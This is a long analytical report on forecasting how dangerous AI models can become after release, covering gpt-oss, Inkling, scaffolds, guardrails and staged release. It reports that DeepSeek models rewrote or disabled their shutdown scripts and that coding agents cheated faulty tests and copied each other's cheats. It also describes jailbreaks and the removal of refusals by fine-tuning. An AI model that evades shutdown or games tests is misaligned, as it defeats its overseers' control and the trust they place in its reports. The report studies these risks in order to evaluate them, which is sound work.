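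OpenAI gave special training to gpt-oss but not to the other open-weight models in the comparison, so those models, too, could be made to do more than their scores suggest. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss adds to what people could already do with open models. This makes the study better evidence that gpt-oss added little in August 2025 than that nobody could make it dangerous.

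### METR's review

The evaluation organization METR reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI supplied an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and results from a trial run on o4-mini, another of its models. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not ask the reviewers whether it should release the weights.

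METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, while the reviewers' table adds up to eight. OpenAI did best on recommendations for drawing out more of the model's capabilities, adopting five of seven. It adopted only two of the six that called for additional tests.

One change corrected ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI fixed the test and ran all the models again. ProtocolQA mattered because o3 had already beaten the experts on the other three biology tests that OpenAI was using, so whether OpenAI would classify a model as High may have depended heavily on it. OpenAI also followed recommendations from the review when it included data on protocols with deliberate errors and described the assumed attacker more clearly.

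The sixth urgent recommendation was to set out clear criteria for High capability, which OpenAI did only in part. It described its decision as a holistic process. When the reviewers raised this again, the company replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. Outsiders therefore know that OpenAI forecast *C*(*S*, *B*) < *T*, but not what *T* is.

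According to a footnote in the review, OpenAI did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than its assumed attacker, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then publishes the new weights. If the start-up spent $20 million on making gpt-oss useful for drug research, an attacker who downloaded the result and spent another $50,000 might well get further than OpenAI's assumed attacker could. OpenAI's forecast would still be true, because the start-up and the attacker together would have spent more than the budget it assumed, but it would not cover the retrained model that the attacker used.

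If ten groups each spend $500,000 on a released model and publish their results, with each building on the one before, they will have spent $5 million in total, even though none of them exceeded a budget of $1 million. A forecast of the worst that the model could be made to do should therefore assume a limit on the combined effort of everyone who works on it in turn. A sensible limit is harder to choose in this case, because the publisher can't know how many groups there will be.

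### Whether the forecast has held

Anyone with enough money and skill can test OpenAI's forecast by attacking the same released weights. This makes a ceiling forecast for an open-weight model easier to check than a rate forecast, because testers don't need to see what other people do with their copies. For a hosted model, only the provider can run the full test, unless it lets others train the model. Giving up control over the weights therefore lets more people look for mistakes in the ceiling forecast.

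A public demonstration that gpt-oss could exceed the threshold would prove the forecast wrong, but the lack of one would be weak evidence that it was right. Most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in making it dangerous, and few spend a million dollars on it. Someone who made the model useful for a biological attack would have good reason not to publish the result.

OpenAI also keeps its threshold private, so outsiders can't settle whether the forecast about High capability has held. Suppose an independent team trained gpt-oss to beat OpenAI's expert score of 54% on ProtocolQA. That would show that OpenAI had underestimated what training could achieve on this test, but OpenAI could still reply that its threshold was higher, or that a model must pass several tests to count as High. Outsiders can check narrower predictions, for example that a seven-figure budget will not bring gpt-oss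 above o3's published score on a particular test.

The estimate could also change as training methods improve and attackers can have newer models write the training examples, so a budget in dollars buys more effective training each year. Wallace and colleagues tried to teach gpt-oss using successful hacking attempts by a precursor to o3. This didn't work, but a stronger teacher might do better. A developer that hosts its model can forecast the ceiling six months at a time, but one that publishes the weights needs a forecast that holds for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

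Premise 1 is too strict, because OpenAI's tests support some predictions about modified models that nobody has tested. But those predictions also depend on an assumption about methods nobody has tried. Keeping control of the model would give the developer a chance to act if that assumption turned out to be false, but it would not make the assumption true.

### Estimating ceilings from thousands of models

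In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked at what thousands of developers had achieved with their models, whereas OpenAI had put great effort into attacking one model. The study covered six general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, using existing scores for about 5,000 models and new tests of about 2,400 more.

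They wanted to know how well a model could do after fine-tuning and other later training, given the amount of computing that went into its initial training. For each benchmark they fitted a curve of this form:

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bz*))

Here *z* is the logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations in the initial training. The curve starts near *y*₀, rises as *z* increases, and levels off at *y*₀ + *L*. The fitting procedure penalizes the curve 49 times as much for being a point below a model's score as for being a point above it, so about 98% of the models' scores end up on or below the curve.

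For a model whose initial training took 10²⁴ operations, the curve gives an attainable score of 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. These are estimates for models in general. A developer can look up the figure for its own model before anyone has fine-tuned it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method by fitting curves to models from one period and applying them to models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored computing, so knowing the amount of computing helped somewhat. Most of these periods lasted only three months.

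The 2,400 additional models, which included members of the gpt-oss family, provided a longer test because some came out as late as March 2026, a year after the older collection closed. The old curves still lay above the best new scores on most benchmarks, with the main exceptions in mathematics. This is some evidence that estimated ceilings on general abilities can hold for a while. The result doesn't test OpenAI's forecast, because none of the six benchmarks measures hacking or the ability to help with biological weapons.

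Such a forecast can be badly wrong, as mathematics scores show. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated attainable mathematics score for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, so a ceiling for small models based on the early scores would have been far too low. On a broad test of knowledge, the estimate rose from 15% to 52%. The later figures include newer models built from scratch, so they don't show how far fine-tuning could raise an old one.

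If this difference extends to dangerous abilities, ceilings should be more reliable for tasks where a model mainly lacks facts, as in some biology, than for tasks where it mainly needs to reason or write code, as in hacking. The better results from filtering biology out of the training data are consistent with this, but the tests are so different that comparing them gives only weak evidence.

### Many derivatives and the best of them

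The curves suggest that people can forecast a population of derivatives even when they can't forecast an individual one. Han and Takahashi could tell little about a derivative from its maker's description, but someone who knows how much computing went into the original model can estimate the score that most of its derivatives will stay below.

A curve that covers 98% of models leaves 2% above it even when it works perfectly, which would be 54 of 2,700 derivatives. Zhang and colleagues chose a high percentile rather than the maximum because outliers were common in every family of models. An ordinary developer can reasonably ignore the outliers when planning a budget, but leaving them out is a serious limitation for safety because an attacker would choose one of them.

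The population also consists largely of models that people published for ordinary reasons. A group that spent a million dollars training a model to help with biological weapons would presumably not submit it to a public leaderboard. The curve therefore shows what people who publish their models have achieved with their usual methods, and a determined attacker might achieve much more.

The more derivatives a model has, the harder it is to rule out the worst case. Suppose each derivative has a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding a dangerous threshold. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 2,700 derivatives exceeds it is 1 − 0.999²⁷⁰⁰, or about 93%. Many derivatives resemble each other, which would lower this figure, but the publisher would still be unwise to predict that all of them will be safe just because a typical one is.

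None of this requires control over the derivatives, but it does require people to publish them, or at least their scores. People are least likely to do so for the derivatives that matter most.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab also did a worst-case study before releasing open weights in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how it assessed two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organizations early access to Inkling, and used fine-tuning to find the worst that the models could do. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

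The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) mentions "refusal-suppressed variants" of the model, which the testers used to estimate what it could do in dangerous fields without its safeguards. This corresponds to the first part of OpenAI's method, teaching the model to comply. Testing these variants shows what the model can already do, but not how much an attacker could still teach it. The second part of OpenAI's method estimates that by training the model to be better at biology or hacking.

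For biology, the difference may be smaller than it sounds. Most of gpt-oss's improvement came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, so testing only those two changes would have revealed most of the gain. The effect of the start-up retraining a model on its own laboratory data would be harder to estimate.

Scores on general benchmarks make the comparison with other open models plausible. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8%, while GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from China, scored 82.7%. Without tools, Inkling scored 29.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and GLM 5.2 scored 40.1%. Someone looking for the most capable open model to misuse would probably not have started with Inkling.

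Thinking Machines Lab did not treat a lower score as sufficient, and also considered whether a model that accepts images and sound, and is easy to customize, might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use. Ease of use also depends on hardware. A compressed version of Inkling needs at least four of Nvidia's B300 chips, while the *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) lists a compressed version that runs on one. The smaller model also scored slightly higher on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, with 80.2% against 77.6%. An estimate based only on each model's best score would be almost the same for both, although many more people can afford to run the smaller one.

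A month after the release, the company offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its fine-tuning service. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists worst-case estimation among the open problems, including how risk grows with an attacker's time, data and effort. Answering that would mean estimating *C*(*S*, *E*) at many values of *E*, which would be much more informative than a single result. An attacker with $2 million may not be much more dangerous if a model's score stays flat up to $1 million, but if the score is still rising at that point, the forecast depends heavily on guessing the attacker's budget correctly.

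Thinking Machines Lab initially kept the weights of its next model closed. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published on November 5, set out a plan to release them the following week, once outside testers had finished.

### Marginal and absolute risk

A model's absolute risk is the harm that people could do with it. Its marginal risk is how much it adds to the harm they could do without it. A model that explains a dangerous procedure perfectly might have high absolute risk but almost no marginal risk if another free model already explains it equally well.

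*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an attacker's path to a harmful goal as a ladder. The attacker's knowledge and resources provide some rungs, AI supplies others, and some are still missing. On this view, evaluators should ask which missing rungs a model would fill in. A high score on a biology test matters little if the attacker's main obstacle is getting hold of a virus.

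How much risk a released model adds depends on the baseline. OpenAI's definition of High measures the model against what a novice could do without its help. OpenAI's comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen measures what gpt-oss adds to other open models. A model can add substantial risk by the first measure but little by the second if other open models would help a novice just as much.

OpenAI gave the second comparison more weight than in its earlier releases because it would have few ways to intervene once the weights were public. This is reasonable, since keeping a model private does little good if the same ability is already available in another model that nobody can recall. But marginal risk is also difficult to measure, because it is the difference between the most that each model could be made to do, and testers have only a lower bound on each. If gpt-oss tests at 52% and its best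 rival at 50%, the true maximums could be 70% and 55%, and the difference would be 15 points rather than two. Training gpt-oss harder than its rivals makes testers less likely to underestimate the difference, but doesn't rule it out.

Small marginal risks can also add up. Suppose the dangerous threshold on some test is 60%, the best open model can reach 40%, and publishers consider a release acceptable if it raises the best available score by no more than three points. If each new model adds three points, the seventh reaches 61% and crosses the threshold, even though every publisher followed the rule. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so the baseline for the next release never goes down.

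Wallace and colleagues warn about this and advise publishers to consider absolute risk as well. One solution is to compare every new model with a fixed threshold, just as the stroke software's maker compared each update with the version the FDA authorized. The seventh publisher would then have to withhold its model, which reaches 61%. It could fairly object that the world would still have a model that reaches 58%, which is hardly safer. But the first six publishers could have made much the same objection, and the rule can only work if it stops someone.

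The two measures differ greatly for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored slightly below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash in Moonshot's hacking test, so by that comparison it added nothing to the best available score. But it solved more than twice as many of the tasks as Kimi K3. A forecaster who was asked only whether K3.1 Pro would beat its open rivals could have answered correctly without warning anyone how capable open models had become.

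## Tools, filters and other agents added or removed after testing

A forecast of the worst a model could do also has to allow for changes that don't alter its weights. When OpenAI estimated this for gpt-oss, it used only basic scaffolds, but anyone who downloads the model can connect it to better ones. People can also give a model new tools, remove its filters, or have it work with other agents. A checksum of the weights wouldn't detect any of these changes, and a provider doesn't necessarily control them even if it keeps the weights on its own servers.

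### One set of weights, three systems

Suppose three companies use models with identical weights. The first runs a chatbot that answers questions about programming. The second gives the model a terminal, so it can read files, run commands and change the company's code. The third runs 50 such coding agents, which share a folder of finished work and build on it.

An evaluator might forecast that the chatbot will recommend deleting a needed file in fewer than one in 10,000 replies, and a person would still have to act on that advice before the file was lost. The second company needs to know how often the agent will delete such a file itself, perhaps after 200 earlier commands, and replies to single questions are poor evidence of that. In the third company, another agent may already have deleted the file and written in a note in the folder that this was the right thing to do.

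The three companies share a model but have different systems. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe an agent at time *t* in a way that makes the boundary clear:

*A*ₜ = (Θₜ, *M*ₜ, *T*ₜ, *W*ₜ)

Θ stands for the weights, *M* for memory and current context, *T* for tools and skills, and *W* for the workflow, including how agents pass work to each other. The three companies' systems have the same Θ and differ in the rest. Someone who controls only the weights controls one of the four parts. Tests of the chatbot support a forecast for the other two systems only if the differences in *M*, *T* and *W* don't affect the behavior being forecast.

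In the rate forecast *r*(*S*, *D*), other agents' work in the shared folder could count as part of the system *S* or the inputs *D*. A workable rule is to count everything the company sets up before use as part of *S* and everything that arrives during use as part of *D*. The folder and the instruction to read it then belong to *S*, and the notes that agents leave in it belong to *D*. The rule fails when an agent can save what it has read and reuse it in later tasks, because an input then becomes part of the system.

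Published test results often don't describe the system well enough to apply any such rule. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models. Of the full papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% reported whether that ability was switched on. Small losses from poor settings can compound. If a test has nine poorly chosen settings, and each lowers the model's performance by 10%, the test will measure 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of what the model could do. Gringras and Salahshoor point out that real settings interact, so a good prompt may partly make up for a missing tool.

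### How much scaffolds add to strong models

In 2023 Davidson and colleagues reviewed cheap ways of improving a finished model, including better prompts, tools, scaffolds and some fine-tuning. They estimated that, for most of these methods, a developer would have needed more than five times the training compute to get the same gain. GPT-4 Turbo's large gain on buffer overflows with a new scaffold dates from the same period. A forecaster at that time had good reason to expect a model's best performance to rise considerably after release.

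Newer models may gain much less from scaffolds. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compared scaffolds, also called harnesses, on machine-learning engineering tasks, keeping the model, hardware and time constant. Most of the tasks came from MLE-bench, a collection of past contests on the website Kaggle. The agent builds a program that makes predictions from data, and earns a medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human entries. The model was GLM 5.2 unless otherwise stated.

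The first and simplest comparison was between a chat version and a coding-agent version. In the chat version, the model received a description of the task and the data, and had to write a complete program in one reply. If the program crashed, the model saw the error message and tried again. In the coding-agent version, the model could open the data, run code and fix problems as it went. Both versions had six hours. Moving from chat to the coding agent produced the largest improvement in the study, and even a weaker model, Gemma 4, benefited.

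More elaborate additions made little difference. Many scaffolds have a rule for choosing which earlier attempt to build on, so the researchers compared four such rules over 24 hours. The largest average difference between any two rules was 2.71 percentile points on the human leaderboard (95% confidence interval −1.44 to 6.60), so the rules may have performed equally well. An agent that worked in a single long session and decided for itself what to try next won significantly more medals than agents using any of the four rules.

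The simple session also did well against four published scaffolds. GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5% of the contests in the simple session, compared with 47.1% with the best of the four. On a second set of tasks, drawn from scientific research, Kimi K3 beat the best published result about as often in the simple session (26.7% of tasks) as with a scaffold called AiScientist (27.1%). A published scaffold had a higher average medal rate than the simple session only with the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

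Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned their own setup more carefully than the others. The models may also have seen some of the old contests in training. But they cite a study of 35 releases of software-engineering scaffolds that also found no significant improvement when the model stayed the same.

Given equal time, the simple session used about $12.12 of model computing per run and AiScientist used $1.95, because the simple session kept resending its whole history to the model. Renting the hardware for a day cost more than either. A ceiling forecast with a budget in dollars should therefore allow for scaffolds that save money, even if they don't raise the best score.

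### If newer models gain less from scaffolds

If this pattern holds outside machine-learning engineering, it will be easier to forecast the most a strong model can do. An evaluator who gives the model a terminal, plenty of time and a sensible prompt will get close to what the best scaffold could achieve. The forecast should also stay accurate longer, because later scaffolds will add less, and it could hold even if nobody controls which scaffolds people build.

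Older and smaller models are less reassuring. A better scaffold might fix the failings that held gpt-oss back at hacking, such as trouble with its tools. Brilliantov and colleagues suggest that training models to work as coding agents does much of what scaffolds used to do, so a model without much of that training probably has more to gain from a scaffold. Many such models are already on private machines, where nobody can withdraw them if somebody finds a scaffold that makes them more capable.

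An average over 30 contests can also hide a scaffold's large benefit on one kind of task. That matters little to a company choosing software for general use, but an attacker may need help with only that kind of task.

Some tools give a model access to something new without making it more skilled. A model connected to a bank's payment system is no better at arithmetic, but its mistakes can now move money. The evidence on scaffolds doesn't make forecasts for such tools easier. An evaluator has to test the model with the payment system or a realistic copy of it.

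### Guardrails that stay on the provider's servers

Removing part of a system can change its behavior as much as adding one. For its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI tested an open-weight model both with and without additional guardrails. DeepSeek released the model in August 2026 and also offers it as a hosted service. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and agreed the fee in advance, but had no part in designing, running or interpreting the tests.

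The assessment included 36 evaluations: 16 of abilities, 13 of behavior and 7 of resistance to attack (Le Monde Informatique, *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). In one evaluation, the model worked in a simulated workplace with a script that would switch it off once it had finished a task. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in one run the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with guardrails, which Faisal identifies as DeepSeek's own.

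Forecasts of 12% for the hosted service and 40% for a downloaded copy could both be right, even though the model was the same in both conditions. DeepSeek can help keep the 12% forecast accurate by leaving its guardrails on, but it can't do the same for the downloaded copy, because the guardrails run on its servers and aren't included in the download. For that reason, DeepSeek's new release policy requires tests without guardrails before it publishes a model's weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

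It's hard to tell how reliable the exact figures are, because Concordia AI's public summary doesn't give the number of runs. If there were 25 in each condition, the model would have rewritten the script in ten runs without guardrails and three with them, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 20 if the guardrails did nothing. With 100 runs in each condition, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

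The model also often seemed to know that it was in a test. According to Faisal, 80% of unguarded runs showed signs of this. If the shutdown failure rate refers to the same runs, then at least half of the failures happened when the model showed such signs, because only 20% of runs showed none. The failure rate in that 20% could be anywhere from zero to 100%. A forecaster would most like to know about those runs, since a model working in a real company would usually have less reason to suspect a test.

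Deliberate attacks also showed how much the hosted service relied on its guardrails. Concordia AI used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and adapted them as it went. These attacks lowered the model's safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, depending on the type of risk, with the largest gain in biology.

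All of these tests went through an API, so the testers could not modify the weights. The results without guardrails are a fair starting point for predicting how a copy with unmodified weights will behave. They don't cover a fine-tuned copy, whose owner may have removed the refusals as well as the guardrails.

An owner can also add protection. In October 2026 another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, tested a different DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash. *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model disabled its shutdown script in 39% of runs when it received only a warning that it would be stopped. When the prompt included an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to between 2% and 2.6%. If that result holds up, one sentence in a prompt gave more protection than DeepSeek's guardrails gave V4 Pro, although the models and tests were different.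 Anyone running a downloaded copy can add or delete that sentence.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behavior can also depend on what the agents around it do. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid counted 20,111 agents, most of them separate sessions with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

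Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code, one of which was wrong. Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the faulty test requires 3, 1, 2 to become 1, 3, 2. Correct code will fail that test. An agent can cheat by adding a special rule that returns 1, 3, 2 whenever the input is 3, 1, 2. The instructions prohibited this and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified.

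In most of the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled accepted or rejected. An automatic check accepted any code that passed all the visible tests, including the faulty test, so it accepted cheating submissions and rejected honest ones. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several experiments, which did not all use the same problems.

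| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
| A record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The audit line helped, since 96% cheated in the same experiment without it. The last row is the most discouraging for anyone who relies on catching misbehavior. The reviewer let through only one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the other agents shown the rejected code still cheated, because they could see from it how to pass the test.

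Both the label and the method mattered. Agents also often cheated before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated. When Vaid removed the sentence from the instructions of agents in teams and gave them an empty record, four of 68 cheated.

Other models varied widely. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's went up less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the setup.

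For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, where the planted honest agents posted no warnings, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

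The experiments show that cheating can spread quickly, but they give little evidence of how often it will. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Real companies will have fewer impossible tests, though they will probably have some.

### Why a test of one agent misses this

An evaluator who tested only lone agents would forecast a cheating rate of 7%. That forecast could be accurate for a company that uses one agent at a time but far too low for one that uses a team of agents.

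Suppose each agent in a team has a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, independently of the rest. The automatic check accepts any cheat, and everyone sees it before the second round. The chance that a team of *n* agents produces at least one cheat in the first round is 1 − 0.93ⁿ. In the second round, 94% of agents cheat if there is an accepted cheat in the record and 4% if there isn't, so the expected rate is:

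(1 − 0.93ⁿ) × 94% + 0.93ⁿ × 4%

For a team of four this comes to about 27%, and for a team of 16 about 66%. Real agents wouldn't be independent, because nearly all of them would be tempted to cheat on some problems and almost none on others. First cheats would be concentrated in fewer teams, so the real figures would probably be lower. The error would still come from the number of agents and what they can see of each other's work, with the weights unchanged.

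This is an example of premise 1, since testing an agent alone doesn't resemble the conditions of use. Better testing can fix much of this problem without continued control. Before release, an evaluator can run teams of 4, 16 and 256 agents, with and without labels, and publish a conditional forecast for each. Vaid did much the same with models that other companies had already released, and had no power to change their weights.

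It is harder to know which of those forecasts applies to a given company, because an evaluator can't try every arrangement of agents and small choices in the arrangement matter a great deal, as the acceptance sentence did.

Adding agents can also make the work worse. When Brilliantov and colleagues ran three copies of their agent side by side, the medal rate was 52.4%, about the same as the 55.7% for a single agent. When the copies could also send each other messages, it fell to 33.3%. Most of the drop came from the agents submitting the wrong attempt, since their best attempts were only a little worse than without messaging. A forecast based on one agent could therefore overestimate a team's ability and underestimate its misconduct.

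### Agents that keep notes

An agent with a memory can change even when its surroundings stay the same. Chen and colleagues reviewed research on "self-evolving agents", which save something from one task and use it in later ones. Their weights usually stay fixed, but their notes, tools and procedures can change with every task.

Suppose a bank's customer-service agent waives a late fee, which ends a complaint quickly, and saves a note about it. A week later, the agent condenses several such notes into a rule to waive late fees whenever customers complain, then writes a small program that does so automatically. The first waiver may have been reasonable, but it became a problem when the agent did the same for every customer who complained. The bank's tests would not have predicted this because they used an agent with no notes.

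How an agent stores its experience can greatly affect its later behavior. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. The gap narrowed to 39% against 32% when a new agent tackled the second problem and inherited only its predecessor's notes. Starting a new conversation for each task could therefore be an easy precaution.

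Memory also complicates rollback. If the bank restores last month's version of the model, the rule about late fees remains. If it deletes the rule, the program based on it may still run. To restore the system that the evaluators tested, the bank needs dated copies of the notes, rules and programs as well as the weights, or a record of which came from which. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on whether such repairs last once an agent resumes learning. They argue for repeated tests over time because a single test can't show whether an unsafe rule will come back.

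Some agents can rewrite their own instructions or tools, so the system can change in ways that neither the provider nor the customer has reviewed. A customer could require each saved rule to pass a set of tests before the agent may use it, much as the stroke software's maker tests each retrained version. Or the customer could wipe the agent's memory after every task. The original forecast would then apply for longer, but the agent would stop learning from its work.

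### Which parts the provider controls

OpenAI and Anthropic hosted the models in Vaid's main experiments, so they controlled the weights throughout. But the researcher, as their customer, built the tools, the shared record and the labels that accounted for most of the effect. Most businesses that run agents through an API are in a similar position.

| Part of the system | Hosted model used through an API | Downloaded model |
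|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Owner of the copy |
| Guardrails | Provider, and the customer can add more | Owner, if there are any |
| Instructions and tools | Mostly the customer | Owner |
| Memory and shared records | Usually the customer | Owner |
| Other agents | Customer, or outsiders whose agents it deals with | Owner, or outsiders |

A provider may still be able to see a good deal. When an agent opens a file of its teammates' code, the customer's software sends the text to the model, so any cheating code in it passes through the provider's servers. If the provider keeps such requests and its contracts let it examine them, it could look for code that returns a fixed answer to one test. To see the cheating spread, it would also have to identify which of millions of requests came from the same team of agents. It usually couldn't tell what the customer did with the code afterwards.

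The provider can also change how the model responds to temptation. Claude Opus 5.5's record suggests a model can resist temptation, at least in this setting, and Vaid thinks training may partly explain the difference between models. A provider that noticed a problem could retrain its model for all its customers at once, which nobody can do for downloaded copies.

But the customer could apply some of the most effective remedies in the experiments. Vaid suggests labeling work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. Earlier warnings also worked better. When an honest agent warned its team about the faulty test before anyone had labeled the cheat, 20% of agents went on to cheat, compared with 82% when the same warning came after the record listed the cheat as accepted.

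## Why a forecast must be more accurate when release cannot be undone

A company that finds its coding agents copying each other's cheats can change their instructions and try again. It can act on a rough forecast of their behavior because mistakes are fairly easy to correct. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so a forecast of the same quality may not be good enough.

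Rollback can limit the harm from acting on a wrong forecast, so a developer who can undo a release doesn't need to be as sure beforehand, even though the forecast is no more accurate.

### How much error a release can tolerate

In an example with invented numbers, a developer who releases a model gains 10 if the forecast about it is right and loses 200 if the forecast is wrong. The loss is only 20 if the developer can roll the model back. A developer who doesn't release the model gains and loses nothing.

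If *p* is the probability that the forecast is wrong, the expected value of release is:

- without rollback, 10(1 − *p*) − 200*p* = 10 − 210*p*
- with rollback, 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 10 − 30*p*

Without rollback, release is worthwhile only if *p* is below 10/210, or about 4.8%. With rollback, the limit is 10/30, or about 33%. Given the same model, tests and forecast, a developer that puts the chance of error at 10% should therefore release the model if it can withdraw it (an expected gain of 7) but not if it can't (an expected loss of 11).

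It also takes much more evidence to show that a forecaster meets the stricter limit. A forecaster who is wrong a third of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting eight independent forecasts in a row right, so eight straight successes are decent evidence of a lower error rate. Equally strong evidence of an error rate below 4.8% would take 62 in a row. Forecasts about a single model may not be independent, since OpenAI made 20 for GPT-5.4 and most of the largest errors had the same cause.

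This supports only a limited form of step 4 of the argument for control, because a more accurate forecast could still justify publishing the system even when publication can't be undone.

### Releasing in stages

The developer could also host the model for a few months and publish the weights only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the delay costs 1 if the forecast is right, which reduces the gain to 9. If the forecast is wrong, the developer finds out during the hosted stage, withdraws the model and loses 20. The expected value is:

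9(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 9 − 29*p*

The staged release is better than publishing immediately if 9 − 29*p* > 10 − 210*p*, which means the chance of error, *p*, is above 1/181, or about 0.55%. The developer would have to be more than 99.4% sure of its forecast to justify skipping the hosted stage. If the chance of error is 3%, publishing immediately is worth 3.7 and the staged release is worth 8.1.

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a company's profits. In each period, the company can publish its model irreversibly or keep it closed and decide again next period. Part of a closed model's value is therefore the option to open it later. A good open model from a rival makes waiting less attractive, because it reduces demand for the company's paid service.

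### What a hosted stage leaves out

The example assumes that the hosted stage reveals every error in the forecast. That stage might reveal how often the model flatters people or makes up facts. But because the provider sees only hosted behavior, it could easily miss errors about what the model will do after other people modify it.

Suppose the hosted stage reveals only half of the errors. The expected loss when the forecast is wrong is then half of 20 plus half of 200, or 110. Staging now beats immediate publication only if *p* is above 1/91, or about 1.1%. The larger change is in the highest probability of error at which a staged release is worthwhile, which falls from 31% to 7.6%, not much above the 4.8% for immediate publication.

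If the hosted stage reveals only one error in ten, it isn't worth having. The loss is then 182, and staging beats immediate publication only when *p* is above 5.3%, but at that level the developer shouldn't publish at all. With these numbers, the stage has to reveal more than one error in nine to be useful. The developer could raise that share by letting trusted testers fine-tune the model during the stage.

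Delaying a release can also reduce the harm from a false forecast, even if the delay doesn't reveal the error, because it gives other people time to prepare. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory that chooses how long software defenders have a new model before attackers do. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, so if both get the model on the same day, the attacker has less left to do. The paper cites a real head start, in which Mozilla used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

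In their model, early access for defenders was the best policy for both the defenders and the laboratory across the range of values they tried. A panel of language models supplied the estimates of what each side could do, so the result depends on how accurate those estimates are. But it suggests that the example above undervalues delay. If preparation cut the loss from 200 to 120, a stage that revealed no errors would still be better than immediate publication whenever *p* was above about 1.2%.

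A head start does little good if attackers soon get a similar model elsewhere. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, gives a formula for the probability that defenders finish first:

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*)

Here *μ* is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, *λ* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and *τ* is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a one-year head start works only 11% of the time, and a longer one would hardly help.

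### Irreversible choices in economics

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, analyzed irreversible choices with uncertain results, such as whether to develop a natural area. They introduced quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

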